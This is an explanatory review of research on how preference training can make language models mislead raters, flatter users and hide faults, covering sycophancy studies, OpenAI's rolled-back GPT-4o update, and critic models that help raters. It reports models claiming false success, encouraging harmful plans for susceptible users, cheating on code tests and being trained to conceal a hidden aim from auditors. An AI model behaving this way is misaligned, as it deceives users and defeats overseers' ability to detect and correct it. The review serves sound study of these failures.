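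Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. In their version, a program also marked which of the policy's quotations matched the story word for word, which would have made invented quotations easy to spot. Accuracy now rose together with the reward, from 49% to 72%. (A curve recorded during training runs from 36% to 70%.)

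They then restored the missing-information problems but kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking, even with the truncated stories. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

The ablation also conflicts with their explanation that the hacking in their reproduction was entirely due to the missing information, because hacking disappeared in a run where the information was still missing. The older model or the way it answered must have contributed too. Flat accuracy is also roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Their main finding was that people approved more answers while correctness stayed the same, and an experiment without people can't test whether that would happen again.

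### Was the missing information a mistake?

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check a long text. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study of debate didn't have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct, and that the original paper doesn't explain the choice. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily assume the list is abbreviated.

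The reply is partly reasonable. People approve summaries of reports they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their choices would have the same weakness. But the hired readers in this experiment could consult the passage, so the reward models stood in for raters who knew less than the actual raters. The reply also does less to justify cutting the stories for the policy, because developers who want correct answers would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

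The flaws in training don't invalidate the human measurements. Paid, screened readers with the full passage in front of them accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% before that training. So a model trained mainly to sound right can mislead careful readers who have three minutes to judge an answer, though whether they would do better with more time is a separate question. Because of the flaws, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary preference training has this effect when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it.

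The corrected run suggests that the effect would then be smaller, but the evidence is limited because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. A trained model that is right 72% of the time might still argue very well for its wrong answers. If readers accepted 70% of those errors, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted. The figure would be about 23% for a model that is right half the time and whose errors readers accept 47% of the time. The trained model would mislead people slightly less often overall, but its errors would be much harder to catch.

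Some real questions also resemble the truncated stories. A chatbot may have no reliable information about an obscure event or a private document, and a rater may be unable to check its answer. Training could then reward the chatbot for confidently making up answers, for the same reason as in the original experiment, unless raters prefer it to admit that it doesn't know.

The programming result also has problems. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read. They didn't test whether fixing this would change the result. The experiment also doesn't test preference training, because its reward came from running two tests rather than from a learned reward model. It is better evidence about what happens when a model trains against a weak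 check and people then use a similar check to judge its work.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that deployed systems trained on users' reactions have already done so. They question how much this incentive affects models in ordinary training, which uses the judgments of paid annotators.

### Do raters prefer to hear agreement?

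A model can also win approval by agreeing with someone's false belief, without inventing any evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five of the assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

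To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these labels, with 71.3% accuracy on comparisons it hadn't seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so this is evidence that raters moderately prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, along with many other features.

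In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it. They made the agreeing answers as attractive as they could by telling a model to be sycophantic and using a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model preferred these answers to brief corrections 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

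Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. Five of them judged each pair of answers without internet access. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement and were probably choosing the argument that convinced them. The experiment shows that raters can prefer a well-written falsehood, but it doesn't show that training would produce such falsehoods, because the researchers asked for them.

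Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, make an important distinction that simple counts of agreement miss. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualification. They had an AI grader score how agreeable each answer was and assess the user's claim, in three sets of human comparisons:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
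|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and almost absent from Community Alignment, for which Meta recruited annotators in five countries. It is often largest where the user's claim is valid, so some of it is a preference for correct answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. It is therefore too broad to say that human raters prefer flattery, because the preference depends on who the raters are, what they are judging and what instructions they are given.

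Training can magnify even a weak preference for agreeable answers. If agreeableness alone explained the results, ideal training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35 for HH-RLHF and 2.7 for Community Alignment. Real reward models respond to many other features, so these figures don't predict any particular model's behaviour.

### When optimization increases agreement

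Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a precise condition for this magnification. Consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its other answers, where r is the reward. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Under the ideal policy π*, the probability of agreement changes by

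p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, with Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate training increases agreement only slightly.

Weak optimization makes the model agree with users more often if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, and less often if they have a lower one. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can reverse this effect. In an invented example, the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. Of its agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. All its corrections score 1. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so weak optimization reduces agreement, but strong optimization increases it by favoring the answers that score 3.

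| β | m₁ (agreement) | m₀ (correction) | Probability of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.39 | 58% |

On average, this reward favours correction by 0.7 points, and mild training reduces sycophancy, but stronger training makes it much worse. Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. Agreement falls from 20% to about 7% with two samples, then rises to about 28% with 16. A developer who tested only mild optimization would wrongly conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

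Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers back to the raters. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all pairs of such answers.

Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the average log-odds in its favor can be negative. Suppose an agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections, but only 1% against a tenth, unusually clear one. The nine wins contribute 0.41 each and the loss contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09, and weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. By the same reasoning, a few excellent corrections in the training data might do more good than many mediocre ones.

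They also conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the mistakes in those prompts. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, whose users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't properly test it.

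To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with several open reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selecting for a higher score would partly explain this, but the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model, so it was a real prediction. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the version before it. The tests confirm the link from reward to behaviour, but they used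 existing reward models and no new human judgments, so they don't show that raters' preferences caused the gaps.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example above with β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.86 points, which would return agreement to 20%. The method needs a program that can recognize both false beliefs and subtle agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They prove that the correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

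Earlier measurements by Sharma and colleagues were mixed, as the theory allows. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their errors. But two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback on users' texts and repetition of their errors, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Even in this case, people supplied only part of the signal, because the reward model used human comparisons for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness.

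### Sycophancy before any rater is involved

Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined this more systematically in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3). They tested each model after every major training stage for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and being too gentle with people asking for personal advice.

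After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in Olmo 3's tendency to echo opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy, and it doesn't seem to be the main one in these models.

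However, the result depends on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that one form of sycophancy more than doubled during the same stage in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These models were also trained with DPO or a similar method, on data largely from other models, so they provide little evidence about PPO training on paid raters' choices. Much of the supervised data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the new models may have picked up raters' preferences by learning to imitate the old ones.

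Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models might avoid annotators' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it inappropriately agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. The effect was modest, but it came from instructions that many developers would consider harmless.

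## Do the failures reveal themselves, and are they harmless?

A developer could accept all this evidence and still not worry much, because training may exploit people's judgments a little but produce faults that are easy to see, do little damage and can be corrected as they appear. The best-known faults of deployed chatbots are wordiness, flattery and odd verbal habits. Users notice these and complain, and developers then change the training. Few products get as much testing as a popular chatbot. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from spring 2025, mentions 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT. If each of them sent only one message a week, a fault affecting one answer in a million would still reach about 500 people.

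This reassuring view combines two separate claims, that failures are visible and that they are harmless. A fault can be obvious yet dangerous, or trivial yet very hard to trace. OpenAI has published accounts of one failure that it rolled back within days and another that took it months to explain.

### An update that test users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

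OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

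An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 70% on the primary reward and 30% on the thumbs-up reward, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the honest answer by 2.7 in the first case and divide them by 7.4 in the second.

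OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward came from. Such a trial can show whether users approve of the answers more after training, but not whether the answers deserve that approval.

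OpenAI finished releasing the update to everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI still considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

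The speed of the withdrawal supports the claim that failures are visible, but the failure people noticed was a sudden change. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. According to the 2025 preprint, the models included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update. A steady tendency to side with users is harder to notice than a sudden increase, because users have no better version to compare it with.

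### Goblins

The second failure was sillier and took much longer to explain. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included creature words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for them to be checked. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed.

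The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI investigated again. Much of the increase came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. A reward that the developers meant only to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

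This reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's answers also went into the examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which gave the habit another way to spread. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

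OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's ratings, a model's judgments or a set of rules. The case is therefore evidence about badly aimed rewards in general, and may not be evidence about human raters. It supports the claim that known failures are often harmless. It is weaker evidence that failures reveal themselves, because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. If the reward had slightly favoured answers that leave out an exception or a reason for doubt, each answer would have looked reasonable by itself, and there would have been no word to search for.

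A goblin is harmless wherever it turns up, but worse habits might spread too. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models. Most models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In four runs where Olmo models had learned the cheats from documents, misbehaviour averaged between about 6% and 13% across the tests. Much of it came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

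The results of both experiments suggest that developers can't judge a small exploit only by the damage it does in the setting where the model learned it. But the rewards came from programs that checked whether code passed its tests, with no human raters or learned reward model, so the results don't show that a model which learns to flatter people will go on to do something worse.

### What flattery does to people

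Flattery is the most common example of a supposedly harmless failure, and several experiments have measured its effects. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, on the side the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI's answer that either defended or criticized them. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

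People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. A developer who trained on such ratings would reinforce the answers that made people less willing to apologize.

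But the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups may come partly from people giving in to undeserved criticism. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the community had sided against the participants.

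The best evidence for harmlessness comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, which included dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, while others decided without one.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the two sides' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82%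 had expected the AI to push people further apart.

They also tested an AI instructed to be more sycophantic. It moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary AI did, though it didn't push them further apart than having no AI at all. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. So flattery did some harm here, but the ordinary AI's advice was still better than none, and users' preferences set some limit on how much flattery is rewarded.

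These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an AI with no AI. Both found that more sycophancy makes people hold their existing views more firmly. The net effect of using an AI depends on how much useful information comes with the flattery. A chatbot can give someone with an investment question facts they hadn't considered, but when someone asks about a quarrel, it has only that person's account.

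Users' preferences also vary with the alternatives on offer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

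In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions or used it for feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The most sycophantic version got about the same ratings as the one with no special instructions.

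Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. This is only weak evidence of harmlessness, because each version had about 50 users in each study. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation. It would probably miss an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, the size Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

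### Harm to a small minority

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. The Llama model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations at the start.

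In one situation, the model tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as violence or drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

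Most real people probably wouldn't reward such encouragement in therapy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only a minority of users who would. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character in the conversation, which didn't need to say outright that they were gullible. It encouraged their plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

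Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these changes. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when all users had rewarded harmful answers. When 2% of users had done so, the scores did not differ. The test questions presumably contained no sign that the user was susceptible.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the test scores, which would give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about its success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

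The model's written reasoning did little to reveal the failures either, because the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can find good-sounding reasons for what they already want to do.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in deployed systems. A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge its answers, so it can only learn what works on them as a group. The danger is greater when developers train on feedback from the people in the conversation, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up signal.

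Developers could find a pattern like this by reading real conversations. If the model misled 90% of the susceptible users and nobody else, 1.8% of all conversations would be affected, and a random sample of 100 would have an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If only one user in 10,000 were susceptible, that would be 50,000 people among 500 million users. In that case, a developer would need to read more than 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing an affected one, and would still have to recognize the problem.

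### A model trained to hide its aim

Tests can miss harmful behaviour even when a model makes no attempt to hide it. To find out how well auditors could detect a hidden aim, Anthropic built a model that had one. Anthropic taught the model about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it makes no sense, and trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

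In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rebuilt model also exploited biases that it had read about but never practised on, so it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. Before it was trained in concealment, an automated interrogator could often get it to reveal what it was doing. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Two other methods, which had the model write something other than an assistant's reply, also failed to draw out the truth, though they had produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original model.

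The individual symptoms were still visible. For instance, the model mentioned that July has "31.0 days". But it concealed their common cause. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its goblins, which people noticed long before anyone could explain them, although that model wasn't hiding anything.

Methods that look inside the model did better. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited many of the biases and when it read the documents describing them. In the original Llama model, the same pattern appeared mainly with chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers didn't have teams of people investigate their model, so they don't know whether finding the pattern would have led auditors to the hidden aim.

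*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. In a model with the same planted biases and the same training to hide them, the words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one of the biases) and "AI", which pointed to what all the biases had in common. The method requires the earlier version of the model, which its developer has but outsiders often don't.

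These experiments show that a model can pass a long interrogation and still have the aim the interrogator is looking for. Researchers deliberately trained the models to conceal that aim, so the experiments don't show that ordinary preference training produces concealment.

### What a list of known failures leaves out

The reassuring view is based on known failures, which are the ones somebody noticed. Suppose a model has 20 conspicuous faults, each with a 90% chance of being noticed, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 5% chance. The list of known faults will contain about 18 conspicuous ones and one subtle one. Anyone who read the list would conclude that nearly all the model's faults are conspicuous, when only half are.

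A list of noticed failures would look the same whether there were no unnoticeable ones or a hundred, so it isn't evidence for either number. Critics therefore can't conclude that there are many hidden failures because a few have been found, either. The known cases do show that failures can stay hidden for a while. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved faulty programs that only a larger set of tests exposed, although critics dispute how well that experiment represents ordinary training.

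Supporters of the reassuring view can reply that serious harm usually leaves traces. If a chatbot often gave people instructions that damaged their computers, complaints would soon pile up. The argument is good when the damage is quick and its cause is obvious. It is much weaker when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel with a friend and the two never make up, because neither of them may connect the lasting rift with the chatbot.

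Developers can estimate how many faults they are missing by planting some on purpose, as Anthropic did, and counting how many their usual tests find. If the tests catch 8 of 20 planted faults, they detect about 40%. If the same tests have found 12 natural faults, the total number of natural faults is probably around 30. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones, and faults that nobody can imagine are hard to plant.

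A second method uses two teams that search separately. If one finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's faults. If its 20 faults are also 40% of the total, there are about 50 faults, of which the two teams have found 38. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. Both teams tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

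Neither method finds harms that nobody would recognize in a conversation. To find those, developers would have to randomly assign users to different versions of a model and measure what happens to the users later, without relying on their ratings. They could check whether users' decisions turned out well, or ask weeks afterwards whether a quarrel had ended.

Such a trial would have to be large to detect harm to a minority. With 1,000 users in each group, it could reliably detect an average change as small as about an eighth of a standard deviation. But if a model harmed 2% of users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 39,000 users per group. Few academic researchers could run a trial of that size, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

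## Can critiques, training and more time make raters harder to fool?

KL penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons do not correct raters' own errors. To reduce those errors, developers can show raters a list of possible faults, give them more time or practice, hire people who know the subject, or train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Any of these may help raters find more faults, but it may also make them object to good answers or make each label more expensive. Better labels are useful only if they lead to a better model, and researchers have seldom tested whether they do.

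### A model that criticizes summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a fault in an answer. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For example, if a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, a useful critique might point out that the kingdom is in a video game.

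The researchers asked people to find as many faults as they could in each summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. Because they might simply have accepted false criticisms, the researchers included some summaries in which the writer had planted a fault. The summary's writer then checked whether people had found it and which of their other criticisms were valid.

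| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With help, people wrote more criticisms and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Help barely changed the time people took, so they spent less time per fault found. People rated model-written summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without it. But the largest increase was in minor faults, and even with help people missed more than half of the planted faults.

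A critique can only help a rater with the faults it mentions, and a model may detect faults that its critiques leave out. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a fault. In the other, the model wrote critiques and a person judged how serious the valid ones were. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

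The gap doesn't prove that the model had identified specific faults and left them out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may, for example, recognize the style of a writer whose summaries often have faults, without detecting what is wrong with a particular summary. Developers could still use such an estimate to decide which answers need a closer look, though raters wouldn't learn from it what to look for.

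### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to Python code and used RLHF to train the critic itself, a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explain each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and these rankings were the critic's preference data. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

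Contractors also reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Neither set includes the bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody noticed, which matter most for rater error.

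McAleese and colleagues looked for errors that people had missed by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. This comparison exaggerates how much critiques help reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms.

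CriticGPT reported nonexistent and trivial bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques reported fewer such bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of unaided people. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

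Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors on a harder test. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one correct and one incorrect, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions to such hard problems, but they sampled only one critique of each solution. They suspect that this imbalance explains the failure. It is a bad sign for RLHF, because training also samples many answers and reinforces those that get past the raters.

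### How thorough should a critic be?

A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. To see how this can affect the labels, suppose raters judge 1,000 programs, of which 300 contain a serious bug.

| Help for raters | Buggy programs caught | Sound programs wrongly rejected | Wrong verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| Short critiques | 195 | 70 | 175 |
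| Long critiques | 240 | 210 | 270 |

Long critiques catch the most bugs but also lead to the most wrong verdicts. Compared with short critiques, they catch 45 more buggy programs and make raters reject 140 more sound ones. They are therefore worth using over short ones only if accepting a buggy program is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

As a model improves, a critic that worked well for an early version can start to do more harm than good. If only 30 of the 1,000 programs had a serious bug and the rates stayed the same, long critiques would catch 4 or 5 more buggy programs than short ones and wrongly reject 194 more sound ones. Long critiques would then be the better choice only if a missed bug were more than about 43 times as harmful as a false alarm.

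McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each problem it named, so a larger bonus led to longer critiques. They don't know which bonus size would produce the best model, because testing each would take a separate round of RLHF.

### What a model learns from assisted labels

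Neither of these OpenAI teams trained a model on the assisted judgments. In theory, the effect of doing so depends heavily on whether the help changes which answer most raters prefer. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, and critiques reduce this to 60%. With β = 0.1, ideal training without critiques would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million. With critiques, training would still favour the wrong answer, but would multiply its odds by only 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If critiques instead reduced the share from 60% to 40%, also a 20-point improvement, training would divide the odds of the wrong answer by about 58.

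McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may also introduce new biases, and that consistent biases in labels can make RLHF less effective. For example, if a critic always objected to a harmless programming style, raters who followed its advice would train the model to avoid that style.

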